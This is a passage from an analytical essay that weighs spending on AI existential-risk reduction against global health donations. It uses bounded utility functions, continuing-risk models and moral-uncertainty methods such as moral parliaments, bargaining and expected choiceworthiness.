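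The decision rule depends on p rather than on the level of risk, but the level limits how large p can be. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would remove five-sixths of the risk that the sceptics estimate, but only 1/200 of the risk that the worried group estimates.

### How much anyone can lower it

Shulman and Thornley's influential *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* proposes a ten-year American programme that includes vaccines, pathogen monitoring, arms control and AI safety research. The programme would cost less than $400 billion, with up to $10 billion for AI. Shulman and Thornley expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and consider 0.5 points a better estimate.

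They support the smaller figure with a thought experiment. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the ways the world might be, given the evidence. They call this a low bar and say they lack the space for a full defence. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, which need not end humanity's future. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century at 5% but the chance of an existential catastrophe from it at only 0.1%.

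Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, approaches the problem as an economist. A simple version of the model multiplies three numbers:

- the effectiveness of spending, where 1% more money removes 0.01% of the risk
- the risk, set at 1%
- the value of a person's remaining life, set at 180 years of consumption

The product is 1.8%, which is roughly the share of GDP worth spending. Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the unknowns. The best level of spending averaged just over 8% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or the spending didn't work.

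Jones assumes a value for the effectiveness of spending rather than measuring it. In the baseline, half of the 1% risk can't be removed at any price, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. In the simulations, a year's GDP would remove anywhere between 0 and 99% of the removable risk. With American GDP at about $31 trillion, the baseline implies that $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. That is less than a twentieth of Shulman and Thornley's lower figure, although their programme covers other dangers too.

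The forum post *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) estimates an individual researcher's effect by dividing the whole field's expected reduction in extinction risk by the number of researchers. In its median case, 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 5 percentage points, which is an expected reduction of 10^−5 per researcher. In its low case, 10,000 researchers working for 20 years have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1 percentage point, or 10^−8 per researcher.

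To compare these figures, suppose that a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including overheads.

| Estimate | Cost | Reduction in risk | Reduction per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, lower figure | $400 billion | 10^−3 | 2.5 × 10^−9 |
| Jones, baseline | $400 billion | 4.5 × 10^−5 | 1.1 × 10^−10 |
| One researcher, median case | $1 million | 10^−5 | 10^−5 |
| One researcher, low case | $4 million | 10^−8 | 2.5 × 10^−9 |

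The highest estimate per dollar is about 90,000 times the lowest. All four estimates come from judgement, because nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen. The figures for researchers are also averages. If the most useful projects already have staff, one more researcher will achieve less than the average, perhaps much less.

### Three choices

The sure benefit, s, is the number of lives the same money would save through global health work. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates that the money it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024 saved one life per $5,500 on average. At that rate, saving the 100 lives in the donor's original choice would cost $550,000.

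The hyperbolic function, W/(L + W), favours work on AI risk when p is greater than s/V + s/K. If V is Bostrom's smaller estimate of future lives, 10^16, then s/V is tiny for the choices below, so the function favours this work only when K, the headroom, is greater than about s/p. The Pascalian threshold also depends on s/p. If the background has a Laplace distribution, its interquartile range must be at least about 1.4 times s/p for the long shot to dominate.

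The programme in the first row lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, a more generous figure than Shulman and Thornley claim. The donation in the last row comes from a sceptic who expects each dollar to reduce the risk by a thousandth as much as in the low case for researchers.

| Choice | s, in lives | p | Headroom at which the verdict flips | Interquartile range at which the long shot dominates |
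|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion public programme | 73 million | 10^−3 | 7.3 × 10^10 | 10^11 |
| Career, median case | 180 | 10^−5 | 1.8 × 10^7 | 2.5 × 10^7 |
| Career, low case | 730 | 10^−8 | 7.3 × 10^10 | 10^11 |
| $5,500 donation, sceptical case | 1 | 1.4 × 10^−14 | 7.3 × 10^13 | 10^14 |

If past humans are the only background and L is ten billion, the headroom is 1.1 × 10^11 lives. The public programme is then worth about 110 million lives saved for certain, which is more than 73 million, but not by much. If only a fifth of the catastrophes it prevented would have been existential, it would be worth about 22 million, which is less than 73 million.

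The figure of 73 million lives is almost certainly too high, however. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so ending it for a decade would save about six million. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million to its recommended programmes in 2025. Saving 73 million lives would require more than 900 times as much, and nobody could spend that much at the same cost per life. If the average cost per life rose to $55,000, the alternative would save 7.3 million lives, and the programme would need a headroom of only 7.3 × 10^9.

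The career passes easily in the median case, where it is worth about 1.1 million lives, compared with 180. Someone who could instead earn and donate $5 million would save about 900 lives, which hardly affects the comparison. In the low case, the career is worth 1,100 lives, compared with 730, so a modest error could determine whether it passes.

The size of a donation doesn't affect whether it passes, as long as p and s shrink in proportion. On the low case for researchers, a gift of $5,500 lowers the risk by about 1.4 × 10^−11. It needs the same headroom as the low-case career, even though the odds look Pascalian, because the gift would otherwise save only one life. The sceptic's donation fails because it does too little good per dollar. With past humans as the only background, it is worth about 0.0015 lives. Counting past mammals by their neurons and lifespans raises this to about 0.14,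 still well below one.

With the headroom at 1.1 × 10^11, each $1 million spent on reducing AI risk must lower the risk by at least 1.7 × 10^−9 to beat global health work. The four published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Two exceed it by only about 50%, and the Jones baseline falls short by a factor of 15.

The favourable verdicts at this headroom are all far from risk-neutral, since a risk-neutral donor would value each option about 90,000 times as highly. If every past mammal counted as a person, the verdicts would be nearly risk-neutral, and even the sceptic's $5,500 would be worth about 140 lives. Someone with the exponential function and the same L has a headroom of only 10^10 when the background is known, and should accept the median-case career but reject the other three options at $5,500 per life.

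Claims of dominance require more caution. The median-case career needs an interquartile range of only 2.5 × 10^7 lives, far below the 10^9 that Tarsney commits to. It also passes with the mixed background that gave a 40% chance of a nearly empty universe, where a long shot dominates if s/p is below about 10^10. The low-case career and the programme, at $5,500 per life, do not pass with that background. As before, a real chance that survival leads to a terrible future would make dominance far harder to achieve.

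### The people already alive

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would take about eight billion lives. Beside 10^11 past humans, that number lies almost on the straight part of the hyperbolic curve. Taking L as negligible, the utility of saving everyone alive is

10^11/(10^11 + 8 × 10^9) ≈ 0.93

of the straight-line estimate. For a future of 10^16 lives, the corresponding figure is 0.00001. The cap therefore takes away nearly all the extra weight that a risk-neutral person would give to future generations, but hardly any of the weight of the present one.

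With L at ten billion, saving the present generation is worth 7.5 billion lives, and saving it together with the whole future is worth 110 billion. Counting the future therefore makes preventing extinction about 15 times as important, compared with more than a million times for a risk-neutral donor. Work that lowers the risk by more than 2.4 × 10^−8 per $1 million beats malaria nets on present lives alone. The median-case career exceeds this threshold by a factor of about 400 and would save 75,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today.

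Uncertainty about background value leads to a similar result. If that value follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10^11 lives, dominance over this smaller stake requires a p only about 4% higher than risk neutrality does. So someone who doubts that value far beyond Earth should guide decisions, but has no idea how good past lives were on balance, could still have to treat the present generation's survival almost linearly.

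The public programme does less well if only present lives count. It would save about 7.5 million lives in expectation at $54,000 each, roughly ten times GiveWell's figure for saving a life. It is the better use of the money only if global health work could not save lives more cheaply with the same $400 billion, which is plausible for so large a sum.

Shulman and Thornley reach a more favourable conclusion because they compare the programme with what American agencies already pay for safety. They calculate that lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive now, so the programme's benefits exceed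 its cost even without counting the distant future. A government can accept this argument while an impartial donor still prefers malaria nets, because they compare the programme with different uses of the money.

The present-generation case applies only to catastrophes that kill people, so it gives little weight to a peaceful but permanent loss of human control. Counting lives rather than years of life also makes the case look slightly stronger, because bed nets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

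### If the danger continues

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high estimates of risk often weaken the case for acting, because a civilisation that escapes this century's danger must still face the next century's.

Thorstad's simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

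v × (1 − r)/r.

If the risk per century, r, is 20%, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth, but if r is 0.1%, it is almost 1,000. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × v, where v is the value of one century, whatever r is. Going from 20% to 10% is therefore worth as much as going from 2% to 1%. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when r is high, because the stake is V = v/r.

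Even under more optimistic assumptions, the value of reducing risk remains modest if the risk is high. Suppose that value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is 100 times as valuable as this one. With a constant risk of 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5 times the present century. With a constant risk of 0.2%, removing a tenth is worth 49,950 times the present century, even though the reduction is 100 times smaller in percentage points. If value is instead constant and the risk is 20%, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century adds only five-ninths of a century's value.

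If each century contains ten billion lives and the risk stays at 20% per century, the future contains 5 × 10^10 lives in expectation. Even a risk-neutral donor would then value the public programme at only 50 million lives, less than the 73 million that nets would save at GiveWell's current cost. With the same population, the future would contain 10^16 lives in expectation only if the risk fell to about one in a million per century.

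Thorstad's argument weakens the case much less for a donor who already caps value. With the headroom at 1.1 × 10^11 lives, averaging over how long humanity might last makes survival this century worth about 3 × 10^10 lives, a little over a quarter of what it would be worth if a future of 10^16 lives were guaranteed. For a risk-neutral donor, the same change divides the value of survival by 200,000. The capped donor's figure falls less because they never gave much extra weight to the later centuries that continuing danger threatens. The reduction by a factor of almost four still reverses the narrow verdicts for the programme and the low-case career, but not the verdict for the median-case career.

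Thorstad thinks the best reply for pessimists is the "time of perils" hypothesis, associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, which holds that the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad considers this hypothesis poorly supported. For a risk-neutral donor, even a late period of safety can make the stake astronomical again. Suppose the 20% risk lasts for this century and nine more before falling to one in a million. Humanity would have a 13% chance of getting through those nine centuries, which leaves an expected stake of more than 10^15 lives. The capped donor would value survival this century at only about 3.7 × 10^10 lives, hardly more than if the danger never ended. How soon the danger ends matters much more to that donor than how vast the future is afterwards.

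### Work that makes things worse

Attempts to lower the risk can also raise it. Safety techniques can make AI systems easier to sell, which may bring more powerful systems sooner. Gilson reports that Jones describes a related trap, in which each laboratory can tell itself that it is more careful than its rivals and should therefore stay in the race. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of their proposals on nuclear weapons.

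Under expected utility, a project's value depends on p, the average reduction it makes in the probability of catastrophe. If a project is 55% likely to lower the risk by some amount and 45% likely to raise it by the same amount, p is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. The median-case career would then need a headroom of 1.8 × 10^8 lives, which is still easily met. The low-case career would need 7.3 × 10^11, nearly seven times what past humans provide. If harm is more likely than help, p is negative, and a larger future or background makes the project worse compared with nets.

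The same average determines dominance, provided that the direction of the effect is independent of the background value. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing extinction and a one-in-two-thousand chance of causing it reduces the risk by one in two thousand overall. Uncertainty about whether a project helps therefore carries no penalty beyond its effect on this average. But a donor still needs some reason to think that the project helps more than it harms, and the estimates above don't measure that.

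### Improving the future instead

Reducing the risk of catastrophe also competes with efforts to make a surviving civilisation better. Forethought distinguishes an action's "existential impact", which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, from its "trajectory impact", which comes from changing how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe. Some decisions about AI, such as who controls the most powerful systems and what rights digital minds have, could become permanent this century. Forethought therefore suggests delaying such decisions, spreading power more widely, and temporarily banning claims to resources in space.

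For a risk-neutral person, these efforts can easily rival risk reduction. If humanity has a 90% chance of survival, making the surviving future 1% better is worth as much as lowering the risk by 0.9 percentage points. For someone with a headroom of 1.1 × 10^11 lives and a potential future of 10^16 lives, the same improvement is worth only as much as lowering the risk by one in ten million, because almost any long future brings utility close to the cap.

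In Forethought's example, creating a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but reduce the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If value is linear, creating the government is a mistake, because a 99% chance of the full value is better than a certain 95% of it. Under the hyperbolic function, creating it is worthwhile if the headroom is less than about 24% of V. For a future of 10^16 lives, the threshold is 2.4 × 10^15, so a donor whose background consists of past humans should support the government, while one who counts each past mammal as a person should oppose it. A background large enough to restore the astronomical stakes of survival therefore also makes the quality of the future matter almost linearly.

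Forethought doubts that a cap can justify focusing only on catastrophe. The cap would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't already there. Different groups could also divide up space, and some of them might use their share to create suffering. Whether the whole future is worth having would then depend on that suffering as well as on the good the other groups achieve.

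Terrible futures matter especially to a donor who assumes a small background value. With the hyperbolic function and its mirrored floor, L at ten billion and only the 10^11 past humans in the background, utility is 0.91 if humanity goes extinct. A vast good future would raise it by 0.09, while an equally vast terrible one would lower it by 1.91. Replacing a terrible future with extinction therefore raises utility about 21 times as much as replacing extinction with a good future. If survival leads to either a good or a terrible future, lowering the risk of extinction is worthwhile only if the chance of the terrible one is below about 4.5%. With L + B equal to 100 times V, the limit is almost 50%, as it is for a risk-neutral donor. A donor who relies on the smaller background thus has a strong reason to choose AI work that also makes terrible futures less likely.

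## Whether smaller stakes lose to other moral reasons

The comparisons between AI work and malaria nets used one utility function for both. Most people also have reasons that such a function leaves out, such as promises they have made, things they want for themselves, and doubts about whether their own view of value is right. A large amount of background value can make utility nearly linear, but it also shrinks every difference in utility between outcomes, so these other reasons may come to outweigh all of those differences.

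### What the shrinking changes

Under the hyperbolic function, one more life adds L/(L + B)² to utility. So if L stays fixed, multiplying L + B by 1,000 divides the utility of each extra life by a million. The table keeps L at ten billion and applies this to the one-in-a-billion chance of securing 10^16 lives.

| L + B, in lives | Utility added by one life | Utility added by the long shot | Worth of the long shot, in lives saved for certain |
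|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10^−14 | 10^−11 | 1,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^−20 | 9.1 × 10^−15 | 910,000 |
| 10^18 | 10^−26 | 9.9 × 10^−20 | 9.9 million |

From the first row to the last, the ratio of the long shot's utility to the sure benefit's rises by a factor of almost 10,000, while the long shot's own utility falls by a factor of 100 million. A donor choosing between the long shot and saving 100 lives can ignore the fall, because a utility function has no natural unit.

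Suppose the donor has promised the money to a friend, and gives keeping the promise a fixed weight of 10^−14, as much as one life adds in the first row. The long shot outweighs the promise by 1,000 to one in the first row, but the promise is slightly weightier in the second and outweighs the long shot by 100,000 to one in the third. In the third row, keeping the promise would count for as much as saving a trillion lives for certain, over 100 times the present population. It would also outweigh the median-case career in AI safety, which lowers the risk by 10^−5, by ten to one.

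Shulman distinguishes what a theory recommends from its "loudness", or how much weight those recommendations carry against other considerations. Someone might accept that the long-term future matters far more than any short-term benefit, but still eat a chocolate bar instead because they conclude that nobody can change a vast universe by much. In Beckstead's example, world leaders lose interest in deflecting asteroids when they learn of their happy ancestors. They would have a point if the alternative were something outside the utility function.

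How much a larger background population reduces the stakes depends on the theory. Under total utilitarianism, the size of the background doesn't change the effect of each new life. On the average view, a background 1,000 times as large divides that effect by about 1,000. Under the exponential function, just doubling the background from 10^11 to 2 × 10^11 lives divides it by about 22,000.

Uncertainty about the background prevents much of the loss. If the first and third rows are equally likely, one life adds 5 × 10^−15 in expectation, half of what it adds in the first row. With the earlier Laplace background, centred on zero with a scale of 10^12 lives, the long shot loses nothing. The shrinking is therefore a problem mainly for donors who are confident that B is large and positive, and these are the donors whose utility is nearly linear over humanity's future.

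### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop an idea of Bostrom's for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. They believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer concessions to a small minority. (In fact, the option with the most votes wins.)

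A theory's number of delegates depends on the donor's credence in it, so it doesn't gain delegates if it makes every decision momentous or lose them when its stakes shrink. A donor with 30% credence in a bounded view gives it 30 delegates out of 100, however populous the universe is.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, offer a precise version based on the economist John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. If the other 70% of the donor's credence goes to common-sense morality, the donor should choose the option that maximises

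(u₁ − d₁)^0.3 × (u₂ − d₂)^0.7,

where u₁ and u₂ are the option's utilities on the two theories, and d₁ and d₂ are what each theory would get without an agreement. Dividing all the bounded view's utilities by a million, including d₁, divides this product by about 63 for every option. The best option stays the same.

The formula gives 30% of the money to the bounded view's cause if the donor can divide a budget between the theories' favourite causes, each theory values its own cause linearly, and d₁ and d₂ represent the worst available result for each theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

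Bargaining can also account for how much a decision matters under a theory compared with other decisions. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on homeless people or on reducing extinction risk. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, under which the second choice matters much more, and common-sense morality, under which the first does. If she applies the formula to each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she applies it to both together, she should let the two die and spend the money on extinction risk, because this follows each theory on the choice that matters more under it.

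Delegates for a bounded view could make the same kind of deal in a crowded universe. A larger background raises the value of the long shot relative to sure benefits, so they would have more reason to give way on other matters in exchange for work on extinction risk. But a weakness of this approach is that the answer in Jenny's example depends on which choices she considers together. Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty. Deciding one thing at a time can produce a series of choices that is worse than another available series according to every theory, but deciding everything at once is hopelessly complicated.

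### A bargain struck in ignorance

The delegates might do worse if they could bargain before anyone knew how large the universe's population was. Shulman suggests that supporters of average or diminishing-value views would then trade away influence in worlds with large populations elsewhere. In return, they would want more influence in worlds where they could do a great deal of good by their own standards, such as one containing only Adam and Eve.

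Suppose the emptier universe in the table's first row and the crowded one in its third are equally likely. The long shot adds 100 million times as much utility in the emptier universe as in the crowded one. The bounded view's delegates would therefore give up all their influence over the long shot in the crowded universe for anything more than an extra hundred-millionth of that influence in the emptier one. Delegates who care about promises equally in both universes would gladly agree. If the universe then turned out to be crowded, the bounded view would have no say over the long shot, even though it had as many delegates as before.

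A total utilitarian has reason to make the opposite trade. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a forum post, considers whether total utilitarians should act as if they had given up influence in a universe like ours in exchange for influence in universes with far more resources. If the universes with the largest backgrounds also offer humanity the largest future, total utilitarians would want the influence that supporters of the bounded view want to trade away. The donor's money could then still go to reducing extinction risk, but total utilitarianism would be the reason.

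The post accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument because nobody made the deal it relies on. That objection is weaker for a donor who is still unsure about the background value, since the donor can adopt a policy now for each thing astronomers might discover. A moral parliament would include such policies if it settled all future choices at once, but if it met only after the discovery, the bounded view would keep its full share of delegates.

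### Fixed exchange rates

The best-known alternative to a parliament is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an option according to a theory. For each option, the donor multiplies the choiceworthiness under each theory by that theory's probability and adds up the results. This requires an exchange rate between theories.

Here the shrinking has its full effect. Suppose the donor divides their credence between the bounded view and a theory whose only requirement is that the donor keep the promise, with a weight of 10^−14. In the third row of the table, a credence of about one in 100,000 in the second theory is enough to make keeping the promise the better choice.

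The result changes again if the donor takes total utilitarianism seriously. Suppose a life always adds 10^−14 on that theory, so the long shot, which saves ten million lives in expectation, adds 10^−7. With 1% credence in total utilitarianism, 30% in the promise theory and 69% in the bounded view, the contributions in the third row are:

- 10^−9 for the long shot from total utilitarianism
- 7 × 10^−20 for the long shot from the bounded view
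- 3 × 10^−15 for keeping the promise

The donor should take the long shot, and the bounded view contributes almost nothing to that conclusion. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that this pattern is general. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value increasingly favours what total and critical-level views recommend, even for someone who gives those views little credence.

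Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that one can't avoid this by insisting that every theory has a cap, because a person who is really uncertain about morality can't rule out total utilitarianism. Baker finds it plausible to cap the choiceworthiness figures themselves before averaging them, but shows that this can hide large differences in stakes. Suppose one theory has 49% of the donor's credence and puts 100,000 units at stake, while a rival has 51% and puts 10,000 at stake. If the cap is 100, both count for about 100, so the donor follows the rival. Such a cap would limit total utilitarianism's influence, but it wouldn't give the bounded view more weight in a crowded universe, because the capping function is almost linear for very small stakes.

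The answer depends heavily on how the exchange rate between moral theories is set. One method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "common ground" approach, is to find something that two theories value equally. The bounded view and total utilitarianism could assign the same value to the first life in an empty world. In the third row, a life would then count for 10^16 times less on the bounded view than on total utilitarianism.

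The donor could instead say that a life counts equally on both theories in whatever world turns out to be actual. This removes the shrinking by multiplying the bounded function by a different factor for each possible background. But a donor who is uncertain about B would then no longer give extra weight to nearly empty universes, and so would be using a different theory, much closer to total utilitarianism.

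If all theories share one scale of choiceworthiness, the bounded view has an amplified version that ranks all options the same way but makes each difference between them a trillion times as important. Baker argues that we can't dismiss amplified theories, since they have the same implications for action as the originals and explain those implications equally well. A donor with 1% credence in this version would give the bounded view about ten billion times as much weight. The size of the universe therefore doesn't settle how much weight the view gets, and ordinary moral argument may not either.

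### Giving every theory the same range

A third approach rescales the theories so that the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes is the same for each. If this range covers every possible outcome, a theory loses influence by assigning great value to things that never happen. Shulman imagines two theories that agree about everything except that one assigns enormous value to riding an invisible pink unicorn. After rescaling, that theory has far less influence over every real decision.

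The bounded view has the same problem, because most of its range covers differences between nearly empty worlds. With a floor at −1 and a cap at 1, only 10^−8 of utility remains above a background of 10^18 lives, so even the best possible future would cover only five billionths of the range. Total utilitarianism has no best or worst outcome, so it would need limits before it could be rescaled this way.

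Ted Lockhart's version measures each theory's range using only the options available in the current choice, so the bounded view keeps its full influence however large the background value is. In a choice between the long shot and the promise, each theory's range is the difference in value between those two options, so the donor should follow whichever theory they have more credence in.

This treats trivial and momentous choices alike. Baker's example is someone who divides their credence equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion that advises people to take it easy. The two views get equal weight, although far more is at stake on Singer's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that changing the exchange rate from one choice to the next can lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series.

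A related method equalises the variance of each theory's values across all possible options, which requires assigning a weight to each option. If most of the weight went to options in crowded worlds, the bounded view would regain much of its influence, but there is no obvious reason to weight them that way.

### Promises measured in lives

Tarsney discusses "mixed" theories, on which total value matters but so do promises, friendship, virtues and a person's own projects. He assumes that each consideration adds a separate amount to an option's choiceworthiness, and that the agent's background uncertainty concerns only total value. Stochastic dominance can then require the option with the higher expected choiceworthiness, as long as the spread of the background is large compared with the other considerations. Tarsney puts that spread at a minimum of 10^9 lives, and thinks only the most extreme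 moral views give an ordinary promise anywhere near that much weight.

On such a theory, a promise worth m lives replaces the sure benefit s in the Pascalian threshold. If the promise is worth one life and the background is a Laplace distribution with an interquartile range of 10^9 lives, the one-in-a-billion chance falls just short of dominance. If the range is 10^11 lives, the chance exceeds the threshold by a factor of about 70.

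The crucial assumption is that total value adds to choiceworthiness at a constant rate, without a cap. If W is the value of the world and m is the weight of the promise, a donor can still add them and then apply a bounded function, giving u(W + m). As the background value grows, the promise and the lives then add less utility in the same proportion, so a promise worth one life is always worth one life. The earlier examples used u(W) + m, which applies the bounded function only to the value of the world.

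If u(W) has a floor at −1 and a cap at 1, then under u(W) + m, keeping the promise gives some chance of a total above 1, provided that B could be large enough to bring u(W) close to the cap. The long shot can never give a total above 1, so it can't dominate keeping the promise, however uncertain the background is.

Keeping the promise outside the function has strange results in a crowded universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to combine a cap with an absolute rule against killing innocent people, which is to treat breaking the rule as worse than any possible gain in impersonal value is good. If killing is ten times as bad as the largest possible gain is good, one may run up to a 10% risk of killing someone in order to save enough lives. But if the gains come from the hyperbolic function and B is 10^18, saving everyone now alive adds only 8 × 10^−17 to utility, so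 even a one-in-10^17 risk of killing one innocent person to save them all would be wrong. Measuring the rule in lives and putting it inside the function avoids this, but the rule is no longer absolute, because saving enough people would justify the killing.
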